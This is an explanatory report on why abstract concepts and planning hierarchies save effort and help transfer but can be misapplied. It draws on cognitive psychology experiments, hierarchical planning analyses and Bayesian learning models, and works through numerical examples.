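# Abstraction and flexibility: why general concepts are cheap to apply and easy to misapply

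## What abstraction and flexibility mean here

Abstraction means treating different things as the same by leaving out some of their differences. The word "bird" covers robins, eagles and penguins, and someone who reasons about birds in general ignores what sets those species apart. Psychologists study abstraction as a feature of human concepts, while computer scientists use it to shrink problems that are too large to solve in full detail. Researchers in both fields describe a similar tradeoff, in which a general concept takes less effort to use than a specific one and fits more cases, but omits details that the right decision sometimes depends on.

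### Mappings and hierarchies

More exactly, an abstraction is a mapping that treats several distinct situations or actions as one by dropping some of their differences. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) uses the standard notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. A state abstraction is a many-to-one function φ: X → Y, where X is the set of states the agent can be in and Y is a set of abstract states. When φ(s) = φ(t), an agent that receives only the abstract state can't act differently in s and t, which is why abstraction both saves work and causes errors.

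An abstraction hierarchy is a series of descriptions of the same things, each made by merging classes from the description below it. *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) gives the example of robin, bird and animal. Merging never splits a class, so two things that share a class at one level also share a class at every level above it. Higher, or coarser, levels have fewer and larger classes than lower, or finer, ones. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) uses the same ordering, in which more inclusive categories are at higher levels of abstraction.

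One concept is "higher" than another only within a single hierarchy. A zookeeper can sort animals by diet or by continent of origin, and neither sorting is coarser, because each separates animals that the other puts together. Lions go with tigers by diet and with zebras by continent. Even within a hierarchy, how far to merge classes depends on what they are for. In 2006, Li and colleagues ordered the state abstractions of reinforcement learning from finest to coarsest. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, bisimulation is at the fine end and groups two states only if they bring the same rewards and lead to the same classes with the same probabilities. At the coarse end, two states belong together whenever the same action is best in both. Two spots in a forest where the best move is to walk east share a class at the coarse end, even if one is a minute from camp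 and the other an hour. That grouping is enough for choosing the next step, but it leaves out the distance needed to decide whether to light a torch.

### The hiker

*The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) explains abstraction with the example of a hike. A river runs south through a forest, the hiker's camp lies just east of it, and at sunset the hiker is somewhere to the west. The hiker plans to cross the river and then walk to camp. Without abstractions, the plan would be a list of movements, such as turning the left leg by 25 degrees and setting it down beside a particular rock, and the list would be too long for any planner to work out.

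The short plan depends on two kinds of abstraction. "West of the river" is a state abstraction, which groups situations the agent can be in. It covers thousands of exact positions. "Cross the river" is a temporal abstraction, which groups a sequence of actions into one larger action, also called an option or a skill. Many different sequences of steps would count as crossing. The hiker eventually has to turn "cross the river" back into footsteps. Filling in the details that an abstract plan or class left out is called refinement.

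Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the hike to six abstract states, including three regions of the western woods, the bridge and the camp. On some accounts, an abstract action is then a behaviour that takes the hiker from one of these states to another. The six states leave out the weather, the direction the hiker faces and the hiker's physical condition. Abel points out that six such states would not be enough for some problems. A hiker whose model has a single state called "bridge", for example, would choose the same action whether the bridge was dry or under water. Abel suggests a detailed model when there is time to think or plenty of data, and a coarse one when a decision is urgent or the details are unpredictable, as the weather is a few days ahead.

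### Four costs that abstraction may lower

"Cheaper" can refer to several different expenses, and a concept that lowers one of them may raise another.

Learning takes time and experience. Ho and colleagues imagine a camper who walks to the bridge every morning. The camper could learn every tree, rock and shortcut and end up with a very efficient route, or learn only how to reach the river and then follow it to the bridge. The river route takes less learning but is longer, so the extra walking each morning offsets part of what the camper saved on learning.

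A description also has to be stored, and one with fewer classes takes less memory. But Ho and colleagues note that a drive for simplicity alone could compress everything into one undifferentiated representation that supports no good decisions. Some learning systems therefore pair that drive with a reward for seeking experiences that do not yet fit their current representation.

Planning takes computation because a planner compares possible futures, and the number of futures multiplies with each step it looks ahead. Using fewer states and longer steps can reduce the number it has to compare.

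An abstraction has to be found before it can be applied. According to Abel, a good one must still allow near-optimal behaviour, reduce planning or learning time, and be efficient to learn and construct. An abstraction gives no net saving if finding it takes longer than the time it later saves.

Recognition, or deciding which concept applies, is easy to overlook. A rule about birds helps only after the reasoner has recognised that the creature in front of them is a bird, and the most general concepts are not always the quickest to recognise. In one experiment by Rosch and colleagues, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. For true matches, the students took 535 milliseconds on average with everyday names such as "chair", 591 with wider names such as "furniture" and 659 with narrower ones such as "kitchen chair". Rosch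 and colleagues call the middle level, where "chair" sits, the basic level. Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, takes such results to mean that people may first see an object as a member of its basic class and need additional processing to place it in a wider or narrower one.

In later experiments that didn't use words, people recognized the broader category first. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, flashed photographs for 26 milliseconds and asked people to lift a finger from a button when they saw a target. People took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to decide that a picture showed a bird or a dog than to decide that it showed an animal. The difference vanished when the non-target pictures contained no animals, so people could tell a dog from a building as quickly as an animal from a building. Telling a dog from a cat took longer.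 Macé and colleagues suspect that the basic level was faster in earlier experiments at least partly because of the time it takes to connect a picture with a word.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, within their own field, recognised the specific kind as fast as the basic one. An unusual member of a class can also be quicker to recognise by its narrow name. For example, people identify a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird. So how quickly people recognise something depends on the alternatives, the observer and the example, as well as the level of the concept.

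### Transfer and flexibility

People call a concept flexible when it applies to many situations, and a person flexible when they adapt to each one. This report calls the first transfer, meaning the use of something learned in one situation or task in another. It reserves flexibility for the second, meaning the ability to respond differently to situations that differ in ways that matter. Coarse concepts favour transfer and fine concepts favour flexibility, a trade-off that could not be stated if one word covered both.

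Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that transfer requires an agent to apply a concept in a larger domain than the one in which it acquired the concept. Their example is Josie, a five-year-old who goes to nursery by car with her mother and walks to the shops with her father. From these outings she has learned that a journey has a point of departure, a path, obstacles and a destination. When a computer game asks her to fetch a magic ring from a distant castle, she knows to look for transport, and considers the unicorn. She can apply her concept of a journey to the game because it leaves out details of the original outings, such as the colour of the car and the people in the street.

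Transfer is negative when it makes performance worse. Ho and colleagues also describe a camper who learns that fish bite best where the river has thick vegetation and looks for similar spots on a second river. If the fish there stay in open water, the camper would have done better without that knowledge.

Flexibility requires the opposite, because an agent can respond to a difference only if its description still contains that difference. A hiker with separate states for the dry bridge and the flooded bridge can cross when the bridge is dry and wait when it is flooded. But the hiker must still learn what to do in each state, and having more states leaves less experience to learn from in each.

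The conflict between transfer and flexibility is sharpest for an agent that has only one level of abstraction, or that stays at one level when the situation calls for another. People seem able to change levels. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people judged whether photographs showed an animal or, in other blocks, a bird. In the animal task, the signals for birds and for other animals were indistinguishable. In the bird task, they became separable about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The signals for other animals and for vehicles were equally separable in both tasks. The study is small, with 17 participants in the final analysis, but it suggests that the brain draws a fine distinction when the task calls for one and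 the distinction is hard to make.

### Description and inference

Whether a higher level is riskier depends on what the reasoner does with it. A person who sees a dark shape on a distant ice floe is safer calling it an animal than a penguin, because every penguin is an animal and the shape could be some other animal. In general, if class B lies inside class A, something is at least as likely to belong to A as to B. Rosch and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and they do not use plain probability to find the most useful level because the widest category would always score highest.

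But little follows from the safe label. Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of object at three levels of generality. The students agreed on very few attributes for wide classes such as furniture, many more for basic classes such as chair, and hardly any beyond those for narrower classes such as kitchen chair.

The order of risk reverses for inference, where the more general rule is riskier. "Every bird flies" entails "every robin flies", but not the other way around. The rule about birds covers every robin and other birds too, so it has more ways to be false.

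The comparison holds only for a fixed property and for rules without exceptions. For rules that are right most of the time, the error rate of a wide class is the average of the error rates of the classes inside it. Suppose a park keeps 90 robins and 10 penguins. "Birds fly" is wrong for 10 animals in 100, "robins fly" for none, and "penguins fly" for every penguin, so moving up from penguins to birds lowers the error rate. The danger is that reasoners tend to learn a rule from the members they have met, mostly robins, and extend it to the whole class.

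Misapplication means using an abstract concept, rule or skill in a case where its assumptions are false. Shanahan and Mitchell separate three operations that help to locate such errors: forming a concept, recognizing an instance of it, and applying it to infer something new. Mistaking a bat for a bird is an error of recognition, while correctly recognizing a penguin as a bird and then expecting it to fly is an error of application. Wider classes make recognition errors rarer but leave more room for application errors.

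Machines and people both apply what they know too broadly. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) includes among such errors the false statements that language models produce in place of specific facts, and cites stereotyping as a human counterpart.

### The claim in three parts

The AI company Conjecture made an informal version of the general claim in a short essay, *Tradeoffs in complexity, abstraction, and generality* (December 2022). Conjecture argues that abstraction makes reasoning easier by filtering out noise and detail, and that generalisation widens the range of cases a model covers. But a person who abstracts too far loses track of details that matter, and a person who generalises can easily go beyond the evidence, often without being able to tell which parts of the generalisation it supports. The essay supports these points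 with examples rather than measurements. One example is supply and demand, which lets economists reason about shares and houses with the same concept but can lead them to neglect what is peculiar to either market. Conjecture advises starting with something simple, specific and concrete, and adding abstraction as circumstances require.

In the terms defined above, the claim has three parts:

- Higher levels cost less.
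- Higher levels transfer further.
- Higher levels are misapplied more often.

Each part could be true without the others. The recognition experiments count against the first part if it covers every kind of effort at every level of abstraction. A concept could also be easy to apply but transfer badly between two tasks because it leaves out the features they share.

The third part is ambiguous because "more often" could refer to the number of errors or to the share of uses that go wrong. The share is the fairer comparison, since a concept that people use in a thousand situations will collect more errors than one they use in ten, even if each use is equally safe. But the share doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does, and mistaking a penguin for a bird that can fly does less harm than walking onto a flooded bridge. Two other quantities make the trade-off measurable. Distortion is the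 loss caused by replacing a detailed description with a coarser one, and information cost is the number of bits about the situation that a decision uses, measured as mutual information.

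## Why planning costs less at a higher level, and when it does not

The clearest support for the claim that working at a higher level takes less work comes from planning, because researchers can count the alternatives a planner has to examine. A planner here is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It has a list of the actions possible in each state and what each one changes, and it tries sequences until one reaches the goal.

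### The arithmetic of search

If the planner has b actions to choose from at every step and the goal is d steps away, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. With three choices per step and a goal 12 steps away, that makes 3^12, or 531,441 sequences, and each further step triples the number.

An abstract plan splits one long search into several short ones. Suppose a planner can reach its goal with four large actions, such as "cross the river", and has three choices at each step. It has 3^4 = 81 abstract sequences to examine. It then has to turn each of the four actions into three detailed steps, which takes four searches of 3^3 = 27 sequences, or 108 in all. The total is 189, compared with 3^12 = 531,441 for planning all twelve detailed steps at once. These figures count only complete sequences. Counting partial sequences as well gives 276 against 797,160, which is about the same ratio.

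Planning at a higher level takes less work when the planner can settle each piece before starting the next, because it adds the numbers of possibilities that a search in full detail would multiply. Four pieces with 27 possibilities each have 27 × 27 × 27 × 27 = 531,441 combinations, the same as the original number, but the planner examines only 27 + 27 + 27 + 27 = 108 possibilities.

Richard Korf analysed this effect in 1987. Bergmann and Wilke (1995) restate his argument in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*. Finding a solution of n steps can require a search of up to b^n. If an abstract solution splits the problem into k pieces of lengths n₁ to nₖ, the search falls to b^n₁ + ... + b^nₖ. The longest piece dominates that sum, so the search shrinks most when the pieces are of similar length. If the 12 steps above were split into one piece of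 nine steps and three of one step, refinement would take 19,692 sequences instead of 108.

Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that under certain assumptions a hierarchy can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, give a short derivation. The derivation starts with a single abstract level that divides a solution of n steps into k pieces of k steps each, so k is the square root of n. The abstract plan also has k steps, so the planner carries out k + 1 searches, each of size b^k, where b is the number of choices per step. For a solution of 16 steps with three choices per step, that means 5 × 81 = 405 sequences instead of about 43 million.

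This is still exponential growth, though in √n rather than n. To make the growth linear, the planner has to keep the pieces at a fixed length k and add a level whenever the problem becomes k times longer. Each level then has k times as many pieces as the level above it, so the total number of pieces is 1 + k + k² and so on, or (n − 1)/(k − 1). Each piece requires searching b^k sequences. With pieces of two steps and three choices per step, a 16-step problem takes 15 searches of nine sequences each, for a total of 135 sequences. A 32-step problem takes 31 searches, for a total of 279. Doubling the length therefore roughly doubles the work, while a search in full detail would grow from 43 million sequences to almost two quadrillion.

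Montgomery and Durfee reproduce the five assumptions on which Knoblock's result depends:

- The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the solution's length.
- Plans lengthen by the same ratio k from each level to the next.
- All the pieces are of equal size.
- The planner finds the shortest solution, or at least one whose length stays within a fixed multiple of the shortest.
- The planner backtracks only within a piece. To backtrack is to give up an earlier choice and try another, so this assumption means that the planner never has to reopen a finished piece or replace the abstract plan.

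The Tower of Hanoi puzzle meets all five. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The first level of abstraction ignores the smallest disc, the next also ignores the second smallest, and the top level has only the largest disc. When Montgomery and Durfee timed a program on the puzzle, its running time grew exponentially without the hierarchy and in proportion to the number of moves with it. They also divided the pieces among simulated agents working at the same time. The elapsed time then grew only with the logarithm of the number of moves, although the total computing time was higher than with one agent because the agents had to exchange messages.

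However, the puzzle is a favourable test. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, object that the length of its shortest solution grows exponentially with the number of discs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and eleven take 2,047, so even a program whose running time is linear in the number of moves needs exponentially more time as discs are added.

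The saving also depends on how much the planner would have searched without a hierarchy. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, Knoblock (1990) found an exponential reduction for breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences before any longer one and so covers the whole space. The reduction was smaller for depth-first search, which follows one sequence until it gets stuck and then backtracks. A comparison such as 531,441 against 189 therefore overstates the benefit for a planner that already has a good rule for choosing which action to try first.

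### Pieces that depend on one another

The sum in Korf's formula replaces the product only if the planner can solve each piece without disturbing the others. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a delivery problem where this works. Cars carry parcels within each city, and a truck carries them along the highway between cities. For a parcel going to another city, the high-level plan is to load it into a car, drop it at the highway, take it by truck to the second city and deliver it by car. The planner can commit to that plan before working out any driving routes, because the vehicles can drive anywhere on their roads whatever they are carrying.

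If a car carrying heavy parcels could not cross a weak bridge, the movements of the car and the parcels would depend on each other, and the planner could no longer work out the loading before the driving. Helmert explains that such cycles prevent a clean decomposition, because the subproblem of meeting one action's conditions may be no smaller than the original problem.

*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1994) works out how much search is needed when only some pieces of a plan depend on each other. If r pieces of k steps each interact, the planner has to solve them together, and the search grows as b^(rk). In the 12-step example, the totals would be as follows.

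| Pieces that interact | Sequences to examine, including 81 for the abstract plan |
|---|---|
| None | 189 |
| Two | 864 |
| Three | 19,791 |
| All four | 531,522 |

A single interacting pair of pieces does little harm. When all four pieces interact, the planner does slightly more work than it would without the hierarchy, because it has also made an abstract plan that didn't help.

Whether a problem splits into independent pieces can depend on how it is described. Helmert shows this with two descriptions of the same roads and parcels. In the first, each possible position is a separate true-or-false fact, such as "car 1 is at A" or "car 1 is at B", and the dependencies are tangled. In the second, each car's location is a single variable, and the dependencies form a simple hierarchy with no cycles.

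Bergmann and Wilke give a case where abstracting a problem by dropping facts from its description, as most hierarchical planners of the time did, does not help. Suppose the goal is to raise a counter from 0 to 8, one unit at a time, and a single fact records the counter's value. A planner that can only keep or drop that fact must either leave the problem unchanged or remove it entirely. Bergmann and Wilke instead group the values into low (0 to 3), medium (4 to 7) and high (8 to 11). The abstract plan goes from low to medium and then to high, and each stage takes four steps. With three actions available in every state, the search falls from 6,561 sequences to 162, plus nine for the abstract plan.

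In another of their examples, dropping facts makes the abstract problem too easy to be useful. The example has, in effect, three switches, each of which works only when the other two are in certain positions. Getting from all three off to only the third on takes five moves. Dropping any one switch from the description also removes the restrictions on the other two, so the shortest abstract plan has one move or none. That plan does not divide the five-move problem into smaller ones, so the whole problem remains to be solved.

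### Abstract plans with no detailed version

An abstract plan can also turn out to be impossible, like the hiker's plan to cross the bridge when it is under water. Bacchus and Yang say that a hierarchy has the downward refinement property if every abstract solution can be turned into a detailed one, provided the problem has a detailed solution. A planner with such a hierarchy never has to go back and look for another abstract plan. Helmert writes that designers can rarely guarantee the property in actual planning domains.

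Without the property, an abstract plan is less likely to succeed the more pieces it has. Suppose each of the four pieces in the running example has a detailed version with probability 0.5, independently of the others. All four have one with probability 0.5^4, or 1 in 16. If the planner starts again after each failure, it needs 16 attempts on average. At 189 sequences per attempt, it examines an average of 3,024 sequences, which is 16 times the ideal number but still far fewer than 531,441.

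In practice, abstract plans often fail together because they share parts. If a bridge is flooded, every plan that uses it fails, and a planner that doesn't learn from the first failure may try dozens of them. Some planners repair the failed part of a plan instead of discarding the whole plan.

Bacchus and Yang modelled how much search this backtracking requires in hierarchies with many levels. Let p be the probability that a whole plan at one level has a valid refinement at the next, and let B be the number of candidate refinements for each plan. When p is 1, the search is linear in the length of the solution, as in Knoblock's analysis. It is also linear when p is below 1/B, because the planner rejects most abstract plans after little work. Between those values, each plan leads on average to more than one refinement that looks sound at the next level, so false leads multiply. If each plan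 has ten candidate refinements and half of all plans can be refined, the number of false leads grows about fivefold with each level.

The worst case is therefore a hierarchy whose plans are neither reliable nor obviously bad, because a plan may survive several levels of refinement before it fails. Bacchus and Yang found that B is usually large in practice, so the safe region below 1/B is tiny and most unreliable hierarchies fall above it, where more work is wasted on plans that fail. In their experiments with two hierarchical planners, Abstrips and AbTweak, abstraction made the search more efficient only where most abstract solutions could be refined. In other hierarchies it sometimes made planning slower. In the model, hierarchies also do better when refinement is more likely to succeed at lower levels, since a failure near the bottom wastes the most work.

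An abstraction that only drops requirements can show that a problem has no solution, even when its plans are unreliable. Any detailed solution is still a solution after the planner removes the details, so if there is no abstract plan, there is no detailed plan either, and the planner can stop after a short search. For example, a hiker who finds that no bridge or ford crosses the river doesn't need to check any footpaths.

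Two programs that construct hierarchies automatically were designed to address these problems. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) presents Alpine, whose hierarchies ensure that filling in the details never undoes what the abstract plan has achieved, but not that a detailed version exists. Bacchus and Yang's program Highpoint starts from Alpine's hierarchies and adjusts them after testing how often refinement succeeds.

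### A hierarchy that makes planning exponentially slower

Planning with abstraction is not always faster, even when the downward refinement property holds. Bäckström and Jonsson constructed a problem in which every abstract plan can be refined and the planner still takes exponentially longer than it should. The problem consists of on-off facts, which can be pictured as lamps in rows of two. The lamps in the bottom row can be switched at any time. In each row above, the left lamp can be switched only while both lamps in the row below are on, and the right lamp only while both are off. All the lamps start off, and the goal is to have both lamps in the top row on.

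With two rows, the order in which the planner lights the top lamps already matters. If it lights the right one first, while the lower lamps are still off, it then lights the two lower lamps and finally the left one, four steps in all. If it starts with the left one, it has to light both lower lamps, light the left lamp, put both lower lamps out again and light the right one, six steps in all. Each extra row adds two steps to the plan with the good order. With the bad order, each extra row doubles the length and adds two steps, because the planner has to set up everything below and then take it down again. For n lamps, the good order takes n steps and the bad order takes 2^(n/2+1) − 2, so 20 lamps take 20 steps in the good order and 2,046 in the bad one.

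Bäckström and Jonsson compare two hierarchies that both work through the rows from top to bottom and differ only in which lamp of each row comes first. At the most abstract level, the planner ignores the lower rows, so lighting the left lamp first looks as good as lighting the right one first. The planner then keeps the order it fixed at that level as it adds the details. Because it never gets stuck, it has no reason to go back, and it ends up with an exponentially long plan that also takes longer to find.

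Alpine can produce either hierarchy for this problem. Highpoint's test can't distinguish them, because refinement succeeds 100 percent of the time in both. Bäckström and Jonsson also prove that choosing the ordering that allows the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. No fast method can even guarantee an ordering that allows a plan within a fixed multiple of the shortest length, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. But a planner without any hierarchy solves the lamp problem in polynomial time with a simple rule of thumb: reuse an action already in the plan before adding a new one.

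Bäckström and Jonsson designed the problem to show the worst case, and their proof does not estimate how often similar problems arise. They consider such problems no less realistic than the Tower of Hanoi, and they do not recommend giving up abstraction. But their result shows that a hierarchy can cause more harm than a little wasted effort.

One way to limit the danger is to use the abstract solution only as a guide. Helmert's planner, Fast Downward, solves a simplified problem that ignores some of the conditions on actions, and uses the answer to estimate how far each state is from the goal. It still searches the fully detailed states, so a misleading estimate slows the search but doesn't commit the planner to a bad order. Fast Downward won the classical track of the International Planning Competition in 2004. However, it gives up the clean division into small problems that produced Korf's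 saving.

### The costs of building abstractions and matching rules

The search figures so far don't include the work of making the hierarchy. People designed the hierarchies for most early planners by hand, which Knoblock calls "largely a black art" because designers had little theory to go on. Alpine took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds of computing time per problem to make a hierarchy on the domains he tested. The planner Prodigy found shorter solutions in less time with Alpine's hierarchies than without them.

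Using one hierarchy for every problem saves the work of building new ones, but the same hierarchy may not suit every problem. Knoblock gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. Usually the doors are a detail, because the robot can open them as it reaches them. But if the goal is to have a certain door closed, the robot may have to plan a route to that door, and a hierarchy that ignores doors is a poor one. Alpine avoids this mismatch by building a new hierarchy for each problem, but it has to repeat that work every time.

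Bergmann and Wilke's system Paris learns abstract plans from problems it has already solved and stores them for reuse, so it does not have to plan from scratch at the abstract level. For each new problem, it has to search its store for a plan that fits. A person also has to supply the abstract vocabulary and the rules for translating detailed states into it, a requirement that Bergmann and Wilke accept.

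Searching a store of knowledge can take more time than the knowledge saves. Steven Minton studied this problem in the 1980s, using rules that the planner Prodigy learned from experience, and named it the utility problem. He calculated a rule's utility as the time it saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies, minus the average time spent checking whether it applies. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds, applies in one situation out of 500 and takes one millisecond to check. It saves an average of 0.4 milliseconds per situation, which is less than the checking time, so the planner is faster without it. Checking a thousand such rules would add a second to every decision, even though each rule is correct and helpful when it applies.

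In 1990, Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described how a single rule can take a lot of computation to check. They worked with Soar, a system that stores the result of each solved subproblem as a new rule, called a chunk. A chunk contains variables so that it can apply to new cases, and Soar has to find values for them that fit the situation. For example, a rule might apply whenever six roads in a row connect a traveller to a shop. If three roads lead on from every junction, checking that rule can mean tracing 3^6 = 729 routes. The rule was supposed to replace a search, but Soar now has to search to find out where the rule applies.

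Expensive chunks, which are learned rules that take a long time to match, are an exception to the idea that more general knowledge is faster to use. A rule about one particular street takes a single check, while a rule about any six connected roads covers far more situations but takes much longer to match. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom restricted what a rule can express, which makes each match fast but can leave the system needing more rules to cover the same cases. Knoblock found that Prodigy performed better with both learned rules and abstraction than with either alone.

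### Smaller models and greater uncertainty

A coarser description also gives a planner fewer states to consider. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that tidies a laboratory and fetches mail and coffee. The description has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee, which makes 5 × 5 × 2^4 = 400 states. If the robot only fetched coffee, the description could omit tidiness and the two facts about mail, leaving 20 states. But Boutilier and colleagues point out that more detail often improves predictions, so the smaller model may predict less accurately.

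In *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022) describe the same trade-off in a hierarchy that an agent learned for itself. They tested it in the Treasure Game, a maze with ladders, locked doors and levers. The agent starts with a set of skills and learns from experience how likely each skill is to work in a given state and which states it is likely to end in. The program uses this to build a map of abstract states connected by skills. It then picks out the most important states on the map, finds the shortest paths to them and turns each path into a new, larger skill. Repeating the procedure with the larger skills produces the next level.

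As James and colleagues added levels, the shortest plans between pairs of states became shorter in all ten versions of the game. Some shortening is expected, since a skill that bundles several steps counts as one. They measured plan length, which affects how hard the search is, but not planning time.

According to James and colleagues, each new level is more compact and faster to plan with, but also more uncertain. Every abstract state is a probability distribution over the states one level below, so a planner three levels up works with distributions over distributions. They do not report how quickly the uncertainty grows. This uncertainty can offset part of the gain in speed, because an agent that ends up in an unexpected place may have to plan again from there.

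## Why abstract knowledge carries over to new situations

Abstraction can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs, as well as the amount of computation. An agent that groups several situations into one class can use what happened in any of them to predict what will happen in the others, including new ones. How well this works depends on how much the members of a class have in common, which the agent also has to learn.

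### Pooling experience

Suppose a camper makes ten casts at each of 100 spots along a river, 1,000 in all, to estimate how often fish bite at each spot. If the true rate at a spot is near one half, an estimate from n casts has a standard error (the typical gap between the estimate and the truth) of √(0.25/n), or about 0.16 for ten casts. A spot where fish bite on half of all casts could easily look like one where they bite on a third or two thirds.

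The camper could instead sort the spots into five kinds, such as thick vegetation and open water, with 20 spots in each, and keep one record per kind. Each record then contains 200 casts, and the standard error falls to about 0.035. The estimates are more than four times as precise, with no extra casts.

But the pooled record estimates the average for a kind of spot, and the camper wants to know about particular spots. If the true rates within a kind have a standard deviation of τ, the average squared error of the pooled estimate for a single spot is about τ² + 0.00125, where 0.00125 is the squared standard error for 200 casts. With separate records, the squared error is 0.025. Pooling therefore gives better estimates only when τ² is below 0.02375, which means τ is below about 0.15.

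The break-even point falls as experience accumulates. With 100 casts at each spot instead of ten, separate records are better once τ exceeds about 0.05, and with 1,000 casts, about 0.015. A coarse grouping that helps a beginner can therefore be worse than separate records for someone with more data, which fits Abel's advice to use a detailed model when data are plentiful.

The advantage of pooling is clearest at a spot the camper has never fished. Separate records contain nothing about it. The record for its kind gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.06 if τ is 0.05, but 0.20 if τ is 0.2. So the camper can always transfer the estimate to the new spot, but it may not be a good one. (A poor estimate costs the camper something only if it changes a decision, and formal bounds exist on how much an agent can lose by merging states.)

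A weighted average of the two records is usually more accurate than either alone. The best weight for a spot's own record is roughly τ²/(τ² + 0.025). When τ is 0.1, that gives 29 percent of the weight to the ten casts at the spot and 71 percent to the pooled record for spots of its kind. The typical error is then about 0.09, compared with 0.11 for the pooled record alone and 0.16 for the spot's own record alone. The spot's own record gets more weight as the camper makes more casts there.

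### Learning the general before the specific

To choose that weight, the camper needs to know how much spots of the same kind differ (τ). This knowledge is itself abstract because it concerns spots in general. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, call such knowledge an overhypothesis, meaning a constraint on the hypotheses a learner considers. They argue that learning from examples is impossible without overhypotheses, and that some overhypotheses must be innate but people could learn the rest from experience.

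One explanation uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to specific and general claims at once and update all of them from the same observations. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of bags of marbles illustrates this. Someone opens several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and the others only white. If the first marble from a new bag is black, they will expect the rest of that bag to be black too.

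A number α can describe how mixed the bags are. When α is low, nearly every bag has a single colour, and when it is high, every bag has about the same mixture. If black and white are equally common overall, the second marble from a bag matches the first with probability (α/2 + 1)/(α + 1). That probability is 0.95 when α is 0.1 and 0.55 when α is 10.

Suppose a learner considers these two values equally likely, draws two marbles from each of ten bags and gets a matching pair every time. Each matching pair is 1.75 times as likely with the low value as with the high one, so ten pairs give odds of 1.75^10, or about 270 to 1, that bags have a single colour. After drawing one black marble from an eleventh bag, the learner can expect a second with probability 0.95. Without the other ten bags, the probability would be 0.75. The learner has seen only two marbles from each of the earlier bags, but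 can be nearly certain about bags in general because all 20 marbles are evidence for that conclusion.

Kemp and colleagues applied this approach to the shape bias, children's tendency to assume that objects with the same name have the same shape. A child who knows that balls are round and cups look alike can extend a new word to other objects of the same shape after a single example, just as the learner can predict the colour of the eleventh bag. Kemp and colleagues also modelled how a learner could discover broader kinds, such as objects and substances, each with its own overhypothesis. Objects with the same name tend to share a shape, whereas substances such as sand tend to share a texture or material.

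Some experimental evidence indicates that children can learn the shape bias. In 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching toddlers invented names for four kinds of object, each with its own shape. The toddlers then extended other new names to objects of the same shape, and they learned object names faster outside the laboratory than untrained toddlers did. This suggests that a few categories are enough to teach a general rule, though it doesn't rule out an innate contribution.

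*Learning a Theory of Causality* (Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2011) uses the phrase "blessing of abstraction" for cases where a learner acquires general knowledge before the specific knowledge it explains. The paper's simulated learner observed which events occurred together in several causal systems. It had to work out the causes in each system and a general theory of how causes work at the same time. The candidate theories included causal Bayes nets, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The learner often found the correct theory before it had worked out the individual systems. It also learned almost as efficiently as one given the correct theory from the start.

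The blessing of abstraction depends on two conditions. The learner needs examples from several systems, since ten marbles from one bag are little evidence of whether other bags each have a single colour. Those systems, and any new one, must also share the general feature. If the eleventh bag came from a factory that mixes its colours, a learner who drew a black marble from it would make the same inference that allows quick transfer. The learner would be just as confident that the second marble would be black, but would be wrong about half the time.

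### How far to generalise

A learner can also use examples to judge how wide a class should be. If a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. In *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001), Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed the size principle to explain why a learner might prefer the narrower meanings as examples accumulate. If the speaker picks each example at random from the class that the word refers to, each member of a class of size s has a 1/s chance of being picked. A series of n examples then has a probability of (1/s)^n for every class that contains them all, and zero for any other class.

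Suppose a town has 50 dogs, 5 of them Dalmatians, and a speaker teaches a new word by picking examples at random from the things it names. Any given Dalmatian is ten times as likely to be picked if the word means "Dalmatian" (1/5) as if it means "dog" (1/50). After three Dalmatians in a row, the ratio is 1,000, because a speaker choosing from all dogs would be unlikely to pick only Dalmatians.

A learner may also expect a new word to have a basic-level meaning, such as "dog", more often than a narrower one, such as "Dalmatian". If the learner starts out thinking "dog" is 20 times as likely as "Dalmatian", and ignores wider meanings, the examples change those odds as follows:

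| Dalmatians called "fep" | Odds of "dog" to "Dalmatian" | Probability that the word covers other dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 to 50 | 2% |

Varied examples have the opposite effect. A Dalmatian, a terrier and a sheepdog rule out the meaning "Dalmatian". They still favour "dog" over "animal" by 4³, or 64 to 1, because the class of animals is four times as large. So three examples are enough to narrow or broaden the learner's interpretation, depending on how much the examples differ.

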